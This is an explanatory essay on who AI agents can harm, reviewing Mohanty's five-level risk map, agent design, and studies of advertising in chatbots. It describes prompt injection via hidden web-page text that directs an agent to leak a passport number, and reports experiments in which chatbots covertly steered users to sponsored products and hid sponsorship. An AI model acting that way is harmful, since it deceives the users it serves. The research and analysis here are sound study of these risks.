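# Who AI agents can harm: a five-level map from individuals to geopolitics

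## What AI agents are and how their risks are described

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and acts through tools, with limited human direction. A chatbot can suggest a flight, while an agent can find it, pay for it and add it to the traveller's calendar. Companies now sell agents that write software, answer customers, update sales records and operate a web browser. A chatbot's bad advice has no effect until a person acts on it, but an agent's mistake can directly reach a bank account or a stranger's inbox. Researchers and governments have therefore begun to describe the risks of agents separately from those of AI in general. In *Governing AI Agents* (2026), Amlan Mohanty, a policy researcher at the Centre for Responsible AI at IIT Madras in India, sorts these risks by who bears the harm, from individuals up to relations between states.

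Specialists do not agree on an exact definition, and Mohanty declines to offer one because the systems change too quickly. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) needed a working test for *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, which documents 30 widely used products as they stood at the end of 2025. To count as an agent, a product had to do most of a task without user input, turn a broad goal into at least three tool uses in a row, change things in the world as well as converse, and cope with vague instructions and unfamiliar tasks.

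### How an agent works

An agent is built around a model, usually a large language model, which is a program that has learned from enormous quantities of text how to produce more of it. A model on its own can only write. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists the other parts, which turn that writing into action. Instructions are a standing text that sets the agent's role and limits. Memory holds information from earlier steps or conversations. Tools are any software the agent can operate, such as a browser, a mailbox, a database or a payment service. Protocols are shared formats for messages between these parts. For example, Anthropic's Model Context Protocol connects agents to tools, and Google's Agent2Agent connects agents to one another. Most agents also have controls, such as a rule that a human must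 approve certain actions, and a log of what happened.

An AI agent works in a loop. The model reads the goal, writes a plan, and then writes a request in a fixed format that names a tool and its inputs. Ordinary software around the model, called scaffolding, carries out the request and adds the result to the text the model reads next. The model revises its plan based on the result and requests another tool, and so on until the task is finished or something stops it.

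How much of this the model controls varies by product. *AI Agents Are Here. What Now?* (2025), from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, includes a scale of model control. Near the bottom, a programmer fixes the possible steps and the model only chooses between two paths. In a multi-step agent, the model's output determines whether the loop repeats. At the top, the model writes and runs new code, and nobody has listed its possible actions in advance.

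IMDA separates this freedom to choose steps, which it calls autonomy, from the range of actions open to the agent. An agent can have a lot of one and little of the other. For example, an agent that can only read a database cannot damage it, no matter how freely it chooses its steps. One that can use a whole computer, clicking and typing as a person would, can do almost anything its user could do on it, even if it has to ask permission first.

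### What agents can do, and how many people use them

Written accounts of what agents can do go out of date quickly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review by more than 100 experts with evidence up to December 2025, listed independent multi-day projects among the things AI could not do. It also cited an estimate that the complexity of the software tasks agents could complete in tests was doubling about every seven months. As of late 2026, agents often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or longer.

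Figures on use are older and less precise. Staufer and colleagues cite a McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies from the summer of 2025, in which 62 per cent of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents. That could mean anything from a trial in one department to heavy daily reliance. Staufer and colleagues also warn that such estimates are prone to hype and conflicts of interest.

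Dayos, a business-software firm based in Singapore, relies on an agent for its internal IT requests, according to a case study that IMDA published in May 2026. The agent handles about 60 per cent of them, such as password resets, with no engineer involved. For another 30 per cent, it diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve. Dayos does not let the agent handle the remaining 10 per cent, which include security changes and new software releases. It set these limits by considering how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a human could realistically check each step.

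### One task from start to finish

Suppose a consultant asks an agent to book a three-day conference trip to Lisbon for under 900 euros and to tell her client when she lands.

The agent first searches her calendar and mailbox for the dates and the venue's address. Its memory may already hold her passport number and her dislike of early flights. Some of the private data it reads belongs to other people, such as the client whose emails are in the mailbox. This access is hard to avoid because, as Hugging Face points out, an agent may need to know where its user is going and whom she is meeting in order to work as she expects.

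Next it opens airline and hotel websites. These contain nothing private, but strangers wrote them, so they could expose the agent to prompt injection. This is text planted in material an agent reads, such as a web page or an email, which the agent then treats as an instruction. It works because the model receives the user's request and the page's contents as one stream of text and has no dependable way to tell instructions from information. A hotel page could carry a line, invisible to human visitors, that directs any agent to send the guest's passport number to an outside address. Staufer and colleagues report that in 2025 security researchers found several such weaknesses in Comet, a browser agent from the search company Perplexity. Some let text on a malicious page work as a command. Others let attackers use specially built links to extract data from services the user had connected.

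The agent then pays, though some products ask the consultant for approval first. At the end of 2025, Staufer and colleagues found that OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent stopped for approval at checkout, while Comet continued on its own once it had started. At the start of that year, Hugging Face wrote that technology companies were holding back from agents that buy things on their own, because an agent with access to a bank account could drain it. By May 2026, IMDA was listing protocols from OpenAI, Google and Alipay for commerce through agents.

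If the fare is non-refundable, the payment is also the first step that nobody can reverse. The consultant can correct a wrong calendar entry in seconds, but she cannot take back the email once the client has read it. IMDA makes a similar distinction between an agent that schedules meetings and one that writes to people outside the organisation. If the agent misread the conference date at the beginning, the flight, the hotel booking and the email now all contain that error.

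### Harm, risk and the people involved

Harm is damage that someone suffers. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to judge AI risks across ten areas of harm, including physical injury, financial loss, privacy and democratic norms. Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. A rare failure can therefore be a bigger risk than a common one. Most people would worry more about an agent that empties an account on one trip in ten thousand than one that picks the wrong seat on one trip in twenty.

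IMDA uses the same two factors, likelihood and severity, to judge whether a task suits an agent. Errors are more likely when the task is complicated or the agent has more freedom to act on its own. They do more harm if the agent handles sensitive data, can change records or can take actions that nobody can undo. Access to outside systems can increase both likelihood and severity, because a connection that lets the agent send data out can also let planted instructions in.

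The terms exposure and vulnerability come from the study of natural disasters. In PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk*, a United Nations guide, exposure means that people or property are where a hazard can reach them, and vulnerability means the characteristics that make them more susceptible to its effects. Everyone whose address is in the consultant's mailbox is exposed to her agent's mistakes. A person hiding from a violent former partner is far more vulnerable to a leaked address than a shop whose address is already public. Saeri and colleagues use vulnerability more loosely, to cover both who is exposed and how badly.

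"Exposure" and "vulnerability" also have other technical meanings. In research on employment, exposure is how much AI could affect an occupation, whether by helping workers or by replacing them. In computer security, a vulnerability is a flaw in a system that an attacker can exploit.

The developer is the company that builds the underlying model, and the deployer is the organisation that puts an agent to work for its staff or customers. The user is whoever relies on the agent to get something done. An affected third party experiences the consequences of an agent's actions without having used it, like the client in Lisbon. Bengio and colleagues use "developer" more broadly, for anyone who builds or adapts an AI system, which includes many firms that have never trained a model.

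One company can hold several of these roles. OpenAI, for example, built the model inside ChatGPT Agent and also runs the agent. In other products, the roles are split among several organisations. Businesses can set up their own agents with Breeze, a service from HubSpot, which makes sales and marketing software. OpenAI supplies the models, HubSpot supplies the platform, and the business decides what the agent does and when it needs approval. Staufer and colleagues observe that the platform's maker cannot anticipate every setting in which customers will use it, while the customers cannot inspect the model's behaviour from the inside. When something goes wrong, each of them may be able to explain only part of what happened.

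### Three questions about one mishap

Risks can be described by the kind of harm involved, where in the system they arise, or who bears them. Mohanty sets out these three approaches and concentrates on the last.

An employee of an accountancy firm asks an agent to send the firm's client list to Maria Costa, a colleague. The address book also contains a Mario Costa, who works for a competitor, and the agent sends the list to him instead.

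IMDA distinguishes erroneous actions, unauthorised actions, biased actions, data breaches and disruption to connected systems. The email is both an erroneous action and a data breach. If the firm required a manager to approve any message containing client data, it was also an unauthorised action. Categories of harm often overlap, so anyone who wants to count incidents needs a rule for choosing among them. Slattery and colleagues (2024) faced this problem in *The AI risk repository*, which catalogues 1,725 risks from earlier publications. According to Saeri and colleagues, they placed each risk in the single most relevant category.

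Someone has to read the log to find out where the mishap arose. Perhaps the model confused two similar names, the memory held an old address, or the mail tool unnecessarily allowed messages to outsiders. Mario Costa may also have sent the firm an email with a hidden instruction, in which case this was an attack. Slattery and colleagues also sort risks by cause, according to whether a human or an AI system caused the harm, whether it was intentional, and when it happened. Their scheme puts the confused names and the hidden instruction in different categories, even though the same list reached the same man. It also requires knowing the cause, and Slattery and colleagues had to leave 136 of their risks unsorted because the original descriptions gave too little information.

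An agent can cause harm even when no part of the system has failed. Mohanty gives the case of a user who tells an agent to delete all emails from the last month and all emails from a certain person. The user means only the emails that fit both descriptions. The agent deletes every email that fits either one, which is a fair reading of the words, and the user loses emails they meant to keep.

Risks can also be described by who bears the harm. The accountancy firm's clients have lost some privacy, and they are third parties who may not know that the firm uses an agent. The firm may lose their trust, and perhaps lose their business to the competitor who now has their names. These harms are the same whether the cause was a mix-up or an attack, so the firm can work out whom to warn before it reads the log. It still needs the log to prevent a repeat, because a stale address and a hidden instruction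 require different fixes.

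## The five-level map and how it was made

Mohanty proposes the map in a 34-page working paper, a type of paper that researchers usually release for discussion before formal peer review. The map fills one page. In the rest of the paper, Mohanty describes how agents differ from other AI systems, sets out five disputes over how to govern them, and recommends six measures, ranging from voluntary commitments by companies to international coordination.

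Mohanty is an associate fellow at the Centre for Responsible AI and was the lead writer of the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), which set out how the Indian government intends to govern AI. Some of the map's concerns already appear there. The foreword, for instance, calls it a critical challenge that a few global players hold most of the world's AI computing power, data and models. The map lists market concentration as a national risk and concentration of resources as a geopolitical one. The opinions in the working paper are Mohanty's and do not represent the centre's.

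### The interviews

Mohanty interviewed 15 people from 11 organisations. Four of the organisations develop AI models: Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The others are Salesforce, which sells business software; Carver Agents, a startup; Reliance Jio, an Indian telecoms company; Zerodha, an Indian stockbroker; Signal, the encrypted messaging service; Partnership on AI, a non-profit; and iSPIRT, a think tank for India's software industry. Eight of the interviewees have job titles in policy, government affairs or global affairs. None of the organisations is a regulator, bank, trade union or consumer group.

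The paper lists the interviewees by name but, with one exception, cites their statements only by interview number, so that they could speak freely. As a result, readers usually cannot tell whose interests a statement serves. When an executive at a leading AI company says autonomy "is not inherently bad", it would help to know whether that company sells autonomous agents. Mohanty also does not explain how the interviewees were chosen, what they were asked or how their answers became findings.

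Interviews like these are reasonable evidence that people inside the industry consider certain questions unsettled, but they cannot show how common a view is or how often agents cause a particular harm. The map depends on them less than other parts of the paper do. Mohanty cites no interviews or outside sources on the pages that present the five levels. The map is one policy researcher's reasoning, and readers can judge it by how well it sorts actual harms.

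### Five features that set agents apart

Mohanty argues that agents create new problems because they combine five features: autonomy, tool use, multi-step action, influence and adaptability. Each feature raises a separate question for those who govern agents.

Autonomy raises the questions of how much human oversight an agent needs and what limits to place on it. A user normally sets the goal, but an agent can infer further goals and pursue those too. One interviewee gave the example of telling an agent "I want to throw a party". The agent could work out the occasion, decide whom to invite, send the invitations and buy supplies. Possible limits include a spending cap and a rule that the agent must explain its guesses as it goes.

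Tool use can give an agent access to sensitive information. An agent that can see its user's screen can read whatever is displayed there, including messages that encryption would otherwise keep private. Several interviewees worried that, without access controls, agents would operate in "unbounded territory". Mohanty also worries that an agent working inside a competitor's product could pass what it learns to its own developer.

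Errors add up when an agent acts in many steps, and some are irreversible. One industry leader suggested multiplying the probability of an error by the number of steps. If an agent makes a mistake on 1 per cent of its steps, this gives an average of 0.2 mistakes per 20-step task. The chance of at least one mistake is slightly lower, at about 18 per cent. (The formula is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, for an error rate p and n steps.) At 5 per cent and 40 steps, the product is 2, which cannot be a probability, while the chance of at least one mistake is about 87 per cent. The formula assumes that errors are independent, and neither calculation accounts for the agent noticing and repairing its mistakes. Both also count a misspelt calendar entry the same as a deleted database, so they measure how often things go wrong but not how much damage follows.

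Mohanty uses "influence" to mean an agent's power to change its surroundings directly, whether those are a company's records or a factory floor. The governance question is how far those effects can reach. One researcher told Mohanty that an agent's risk depends mainly on this reach.

Adaptability comes from memory and from the personal context an agent builds up. An agent given a broad goal such as "help me advance in my career" can carry what it learns from one session to the next. Its behaviour could drift over time, or it could learn how to manipulate its user. Interviewees disagreed about how adaptable agents had become by early 2026. One insisted that humans still choose the data, rules and goals, while another believed that agents were already setting their own goals and improving themselves.

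Mohanty's description of the features as unique is hard to defend for each one separately. A conventional trading program already buys and sells without human approval, and its trades affect real prices. The *India AI Governance Guidelines* mention high-speed trading as a setting where direct human oversight does not work, and suggest automatic circuit breakers instead. Mohanty's stronger claim is that the features matter in combination. They still overlap, because a software agent can only influence things through its tools.

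Other accounts use fewer factors. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the important difference between agents and earlier generative models is that agents can act. Enterprise AI World's *AI Governance in the Age of Agentic AI* treats IMDA's two factors, autonomy and range of action, as enough to determine an agent's risk profile. Mohanty's longer list is useful mainly because it includes multi-step action and adaptability, which both concern how an agent behaves over time. An agent might have limited access and a diligent supervisor when it is approved, and still accumulate errors or change its behavior over the following months.

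### Why Mohanty asks who bears the harm

People usually sort AI risks by what goes wrong. The *India AI Governance Guidelines* list six categories: malicious use, bias and discrimination, transparency failures, systemic risks, loss of control, and threats to national security. Mohanty keeps these almost unchanged in the working paper and expects agents to make some of them worse. As people let agents handle their health records and pay their bills, for example, scammers will have more to gain from hijacking one.

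Some harms do not fit neatly into any of the six. Suppose an agent has no access to email but discovers that it can send a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation. It could violate someone's privacy this way without an attacker, a malfunction or a broken permission.

Mohanty's larger reason is that harm spreads from one level to another. An espionage operation carried out with agents might begin with a violation of personal data and a breach of an organisation's systems. It could then raise national security concerns and, depending on who was behind it, become a dispute between states. Under the six categories, an official could correctly label all of this malicious use, but the label would stay the same as the number of victims grew. Sorting by who bears the harm would show the new victims at each stage.

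This is a fair point, but lists of failures are also useful. SFLC.in's *Agentic AI*, an explainer from an Indian digital-rights group, sorts the risks under five headings, including prompt injection, "scope creep" and gaps in accountability. It illustrates most of them with one request to book the cheapest flight from Delhi to Mumbai. An agent might choose a six-hour layover, upgrade the ticket without asking or give the card details to a fraudulent site. Each failure suggests a precaution, such as narrower permissions or a check before payment, that we couldn't work out just from knowing that the traveller is an "individual".

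But the traveller is also almost the only person harmed in that explainer. Other guidance has a similarly narrow audience. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a report for the Australian government, covers failures that arise when agents interact. It is for organisations that deploy agents or deal with them, and does not directly analyse interactions between consumers' agents. The essay *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom* complains more generally that a web search for the risks of agentic AI mostly turns up advice to organisations on defending themselves. Mohanty's map can at least include people who will never deploy an agent or read such advice.

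### The map itself

The map is a table with five rows. Each row has a short list of risks and one hypothetical example.

| Level | Risks, in Mohanty's terms | Example, shortened |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | Privacy and data exposure; loss of autonomy; financial harm; emotional manipulation; and also physical injury; adverse impact on health and well-being | An agent that knows its user from intimate conversations and personal databases shows them emotionally manipulative ads, and does not disclose what information it used |
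| Organisational | Operational disruption; security exposure; loss of trade secrets; reputational damage | A malicious agent with access to critical systems deletes a company's entire production codebase, the code its live products run on |
| National | Data sovereignty; market concentration; cyber attacks on critical infrastructure | Agents on public digital infrastructure send citizens' personal data to foreign companies, which use it to train AI |
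| Societal | Erosion of societal trust; labour displacement; environmental degradation | Agents that write code faster, better and far more cheaply than people wipe out a service industry within months |
| Geopolitical | Concentration of resources; cyberwarfare; cross-border disputes | Non-state actors use autonomous agents to disrupt energy grids in a foreign country, causing tension across the border |

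The entries mix harms, such as physical injury, with causes of harm, such as a cyber attack, and things a state wants to protect, such as data sovereignty. One example also changed when it was added to the map. Elsewhere in the paper, an executive recalls "erroneous" agents deleting a production codebase, but in the map the agent that does this is "malicious", which makes the deletion an attack rather than a mistake.

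### How well it works as a classification

The map is little help in ranking risks, because it includes no probabilities or measure of severity, and a harm's level is not a substitute for either. For example, an agent that causes a person's death does individual harm, while one that leaks a minor trade secret does organisational harm. The death is more serious, even though organisational harm is in a lower row of the map.

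The map doesn't set thresholds between levels either. If a clinic's agent sends one patient's file to a foreign AI company, this is a privacy harm to an individual. If agents across the health service send ten million files, the harm closely resembles the map's national example. Mohanty does not indicate where one becomes the other. Perhaps the harm becomes national once the state can no longer decide where its citizens' data goes, however many files are sent. That test would be workable, but Mohanty doesn't propose it.

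More fundamentally, not every row identifies who bears the harm. "Geopolitical" describes an arena in which states deal with one another, not a party that can suffer a loss, complain about it and receive compensation, as a person or a firm can. In the sentence that introduces the table, Mohanty lists only four parties: individuals, organisations, nation states and society as a whole, so the fifth row has no party of its own. In its example, the victims are the country that loses power and the people who live there, and the map already has rows for both.

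This is why cyberattacks appear twice. An energy grid is critical infrastructure, so an attack on one belongs in the national row, yet Mohanty uses such an attack as the geopolitical example. Some overlap is intentional, since one event in a cascade can harm several parties. But here the same damage to the same country fits two rows before anything has spread. Asking whether the attack came from abroad could separate the rows, but that requires attribution, which can take months. It also brings back the question of how the harm arose, which Mohanty set aside to concentrate on who is affected.

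The map has no row for groups within a society, such as children or minorities. This is surprising given Mohanty's work on the *India AI Governance Guidelines*, which came out four months earlier. Beyond their six categories, the guidelines describe a "special need to protect vulnerable groups". Their examples are children, whom recommendation algorithms can keep hooked at the expense of their well-being, and women, who suffer most from sexual deepfakes. The guidelines also recommend a system for classifying risks that takes such groups into account.

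The five-level table omits discrimination, one of the risk categories that Mohanty carries over from the guidelines. Such an omission matters most when a harm is visible only in the aggregate. If a letting agency's AI agent turned down applicants from one minority slightly more often than others, each rejected applicant would see an ordinary refusal, and the agency might notice nothing. The pattern would appear only when somebody compared the groups.

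Founding Fuel's *How Rogue AI Agents Could Blindside India* (2026), an essay by the former banker Anindya Dutta, describes a similar case. A welfare ministry gives an agent the power to freeze suspicious payments, and poor training data or an overly strict setting leads it to cut off many legitimate pensioners and scholarship holders in one Indian state. On the map, this would probably count as financial harm to individuals. That label fits each person's loss, but it leaves out that they all lost their money together, because of where they live, and with no clear way to appeal.

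The paper puts the national level before the societal level in its table, but after it in the executive summary and recommendations. Mohanty writes that harm spreads "sometimes sequentially, but also in unstructured and unanticipated ways", so it makes more sense to treat the levels as an unordered list. If harm always moved through the levels in order, the inconsistency would be serious, because an assessor would not know where to look next.

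### A prompt for assessors

The best defence of the map is that it was meant to prompt people who assess risks to think about victims they would otherwise forget, not to measure anything. That is a legitimate purpose. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), from Australia's Gradient Institute, treats identifying and analysing risks as the critical early stages of managing them, and it offers organisations tools to adapt to their own circumstances rather than fixed frameworks. Nobody needs a probability at this stage, and missing a victim is a worse mistake than having an untidy category.

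Dutta illustrates this with another scenario, set in one of the more than 2,100 offices in India that handle finance, legal and other work for large global companies. The office lets an agent pay a client's invoices directly. Criminals break into a supplier's portal and change the bank details on a batch of invoices, and the agent pays those invoices at three in the morning.

An assessor in that office would naturally start with the client's lost money and the office's own reputation, both of which are organisational harms. At the individual level, she might think of the owner of a small supplier who is now waiting to be paid. At the national level, she might consider Dutta's point that the sector depends on the trust of foreign boards, so one serious case could cost far more than the stolen money. Mohanty's list of national risks does not include this, so the heading would have helped her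 more than the entries beneath it. At the geopolitical level, she might note that the client is abroad and that a dispute over who repays the money may cross a border. For society as a whole, she might reasonably write "none".

Such a prompt is weak because it gives an assessor no reason to stop. With enough imagination, almost any mistake can end in an international incident, and the map does not help separate the likely paths from the far-fetched ones. Mohanty also claims more for the map than this defence does. In the conclusion, Mohanty calls the framework "not a theoretical construct" but a description of what happens when people deploy powerful systems without adequate guardrails. Supporting that claim would require records of real failures spreading from one level to another, but the paper's only full demonstration is an invented bank fraud.

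### The matrix that Mohanty did not build

Mohanty suggests making the map more precise with a matrix of risk levels, agent features and the likelihood of cascading impact, which could serve as "a useful diagnostic tool". The suggestion is one sentence long and has no drawing or example. It is also slightly ambiguous, because "risk levels" could mean the map's five levels or grades such as high and low.

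If it means the map, the matrix would have five rows for the levels and five columns for the features. Each of the 25 cells would estimate how likely a failure connected with that feature is to spread to or from that level. For tool use at the organisational level, for instance, an assessor would ask whether the agent can change records that other firms rely on. A read-only agent would score low there, far below one that can issue payments.

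Filling in the cells would be the hard part, because it would require detailed incident reports showing how often past failures of each kind had gone on to harm other parties. In the same passage, Mohanty calls for voluntary reporting systems that do not punish those who report. The *India AI Governance Guidelines* similarly propose a national database that would record what harm occurred, how AI contributed and what the main causes were. Without such data, the 25 cells would contain guesses, and expressing them as numbers could make them look more reliable than they are.

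The grid would also treat the features separately, although Mohanty argues that they are dangerous together. An assessor might tolerate broad access if a human approves every action, or autonomy if the agent can access very little, but should worry about an agent with both. No single column would show that combination. The two-factor approach that Enterprise AI World describes is cruder, but it covers this case directly by treating broad access with minimal oversight as high risk.

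Nobody appears to have built the matrix, or published any other use or criticism of the framework, between March and early December 2026. Dutta's August essay covers much of the same ground, including a bank and a power grid, and refers to the government's guidelines but not to Mohanty's paper. Nine months is not long in policy research, so the lack of response is weak evidence about the map's quality. It does leave even basic questions without an independent check, such as whether two assessors would choose the same rows for the same incident. A search for later citations may also turn up a different work with the same main title, Noam Kolt's 2026 law review article *Governing AI Agents*, which approaches the subject through the economic theory of principals and agents.

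## Individuals: advertising inside AI assistants

The map's example of individual harm is an agent that secretly uses intimate knowledge of its user to show them emotionally manipulative ads. Some of this already exists. ChatGPT has carried ads since February 2026 and chooses them partly from what users write. In experiments, chatbots instructed to push certain products were very good at it. But those chatbots worked differently from ChatGPT's ads, so the experiments are better evidence of what an assistant could do than of what ChatGPT does now.

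### Ads in ChatGPT

OpenAI announced its plans for ads in ChatGPT on 16 January 2026. *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Google said two days earlier that it had no current plans for ads in its Gemini app. OpenAI's test started in the United States on 9 February, for adults on the free plan and the low-cost Go plan. The more expensive plans have no ads.

The original rules appear in OpenAI's *Reklaamide testimine ChatGPT‑s* (2026; Estonian for "Testing ads in ChatGPT"). Each ad is labeled "sponsored" and appears apart from the answer, and OpenAI promises that ads do not influence answers. The system chooses ads by matching advertisers' submissions to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the ads they have interacted with. Someone asking about recipes might see an ad for a meal kit. Advertisers receive only totals, such as the number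 of clicks, not users' chats or personal details. Users can find out why they are seeing a particular ad, so under these rules ChatGPT already differs from the secretive agent in the map.

Ad selection now involves a language model. Osmundson (2026) reported in October, in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, that the model interprets what the user wants over several turns of conversation. Advertisers compete in an auction based on relevance as well as price, and they pay per click or per thousand views.

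OpenAI has loosened its ad rules as its ad business has grown. In February it kept ads away from health, mental health and politics. By August it was allowing some health and finance ads and had changed its rules four times since March (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*). That month it also began introducing ads in 31 European countries (Kitson, 2026, *ChatGPT ads are being rolled out to 31 European countries*). By 31 August, ad revenue was running at $1 billion a year.

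That figure comes from *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of assistants that sell both ads and subscriptions. OpenAI's main argument for ads is that they pay for free access, and the model partly supports this. Ads can bring a useful service to more people, but they can also leave other users worse off, including subscribers who never see an ad.

Other companies have made different choices. Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, compared official policies as of May 2026. Microsoft's Copilot shows ads below its answers, with a short explanation of how they relate to the conversation. Meta may use people's conversations with its AI to personalise ads elsewhere on its platforms. Anthropic has pledged to keep its assistant, Claude, free of ads. The pledge rules out sponsored links next to conversations, advertiser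 influence on answers and product placements the user has not asked for.

Checking a promise that advertisers do not influence answers is much harder than checking whether a sponsored link appears on the screen, which anyone can do. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, objects that without access to the training process, users cannot tell whether OpenAI has adjusted its model to favour a product.

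*ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries*, by SE Ranking, a company that sells search-marketing software, reports that in 96 per cent of ad placements, the advertiser was not among the sources cited in the answer. This is mildly reassuring, but it only partially checks whether advertising influences answers. A better test would compare how often the same companies appear in answers before and after they start paying for ads.

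### Who sees the ads

In August 2026, Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa published an audit, *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*. Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa later described it for the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, in *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (2026). The researchers set up 91 accounts that posed as people of different incomes and racial groups, based on the demographics of real neighbourhoods. According to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them*, the accounts held more than 127,000 conversations and received 3,602 ads, about one for every 35 conversations. SE Ranking, which used only commercial prompts, found ads on 26 per cent of them.

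Accounts with lower incomes were more likely to see ads. Each additional $1,000 of median household income multiplied the odds of seeing one by 0.98. If that pattern holds across the whole income range, an extra $50,000 would cut the odds by almost two-thirds (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36).

The audit could not establish why. Advertisers might have targeted these accounts, or the simulated users might have held different kinds of conversation. The researchers found no significant effect of race but cautioned that their sample was too small to settle the question.

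They also found that the ads were clearly separated from the answers, as OpenAI had promised. Most promoted a company in general rather than a particular product. These ads look much like the ones websites have shown for decades, and the map's example requires more intrusive advertising.

### When the chatbot is the salesperson

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested what happens when the sales pitch is part of the conversation. They ran two experiments, preregistering their predictions before collecting data. The participants, 2,012 regular ebook readers in the US, each chose one book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles, expecting to receive it afterwards. Some used an ordinary search page, and the rest talked to a chatbot based on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

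The software randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so the sponsored books were no better than the others on average. Someone choosing at random would pick one about 20 per cent of the time.

| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in share keeping the book after debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books listed first | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points (not significant) |
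| Chatbot, sponsored books shown first but described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

Replacing the search page with a chatbot made little difference by itself, and the gap between the first two rows is small enough to be chance. Telling the chatbot to persuade made a big difference, which was similar for all five models. Labels and a warning lowered the rate by 5.7 points, which could also be chance. Chatbots that had to hide their intent were less effective but still sold far more sponsored books than neutral chatbots.

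After choosing a book, participants said whether they had noticed any bias, and those who had noticed some named the products they thought the system had favoured. The detection score is the share of those products that were sponsored, with a zero for anyone who noticed nothing. Only 22 per cent of people who used the openly persuasive chatbot and 15 per cent of those who used the concealed version reported any bias, but those who did usually named the right books.

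A score of 35 per cent seems strangely low for participants who were shown labels. Salvi and colleagues suggest that they saw the labels but did not connect them with the chatbot's advice. Alternatively, some participants may not have considered an openly labelled promotion to be bias, in which case the score understates what they knew.

The researchers also tested whether people wanted the books by letting them keep their choice or exchange it for one dollar. Between 30 and 39 per cent kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups. Salvi and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the chatbots had created genuine conviction. That seems too strong, because most people in every group preferred a dollar to a book that cost $7.40 on average. The result does show that persuaded readers were no less attached to their choices than other readers.

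The participants then learned the purpose of the experiment and which books were sponsored, and chose again. In the persuasion groups, the share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it the first time. In the search group, the share hardly changed. Some people evidently minded that a chatbot had steered them, although most stuck with their decision.

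The map specifically mentions emotional manipulation, so it matters how the chatbots persuaded people. Superlatives and emotional language were 96 percentage points more common in descriptions of sponsored books than of other books. Because nearly every sponsored pitch used them, the researchers could not tell whether they affected sales. Adding caveats to the other books and describing them briefly and flatly were less obvious techniques, but they were the most closely associated with a sale. Tailoring the pitch to the reader was also clearly associated with a sale. These are correlations, since the models chose their own techniques as each conversation developed.

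A cheap ebook is a low-stakes purchase, and each participant had only one conversation. The chatbot had access only to what a reader had just told it about their taste in books, not to years of private messages. Salvi and colleagues point out that choosing the sponsored books at random may also have understated the effect, since a real advertiser would match products to people.

### Which side a model takes

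In the book experiment, the researchers explicitly told the models to persuade. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models a weaker instruction in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*. Each model acted as a booking assistant for a travel company that earned commission from certain airlines. Its instructions encouraged but did not require it to favour those airlines. It then had to recommend either a sponsored flight or another at roughly half the price.

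Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83 per cent of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50 per cent and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28 per cent. Developers have since released newer models, so the ranking is dated.

The models also treated customers differently according to their apparent wealth, which Wu and colleagues conveyed through details such as occupation. On average, privileged customers got the expensive recommendation 64 per cent of the time and disadvantaged ones 49 per cent. This could be a crude form of consideration, since a wealthy traveller loses less by overpaying. To examine it more closely, the researchers gave the models exact figures for the user's wealth and the company's commission, and fitted this formula to their choices:

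log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α + β(cₙ − cₛ)/w + γrcₛ

Here cₛ and cₙ are the prices of the sponsored and non-sponsored flights, w is the user's wealth and r is the commission rate. The first term, α, is the model's general leaning towards the sponsor. A high β means the model responds strongly to the cost relative to the user's wealth, and a high γ means it responds to the company's earnings. Overpaying by $700 takes ten times as large a share of wealth from a person with $20,000 as from a person with $200,000.

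Most models responded to the user's wealth, generally favouring the sponsor less when the user looked poor. They responded less consistently to the commission, which suggests that many favoured the sponsor because of a hint in their instructions rather than by working out what would earn the company most. Poorer users were not reliably protected, since the models still recommended the expensive flight 21 per cent of the time when users could afford only the cheaper one.

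In another test, the user had already chosen a non-sponsored flight and wanted to book it. Every model sometimes brought up a sponsored alternative anyway. Wu and colleagues detected no false statements about either flight, but when the models mentioned the alternative, they failed to disclose the sponsorship 65 per cent of the time on average.

A company could try to fix this by telling its model to put the customer first. That worked at least partly for many of the models, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90 per cent of the time even when told to serve only the customer. Companies therefore need to test such an instruction on the model they use.

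### A request that helps, and one case where it doesn't

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated these experiments on ten open-weight models, plus GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The main finding held up. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9 per cent of the time on average, ranging from 17 to 81 per cent.

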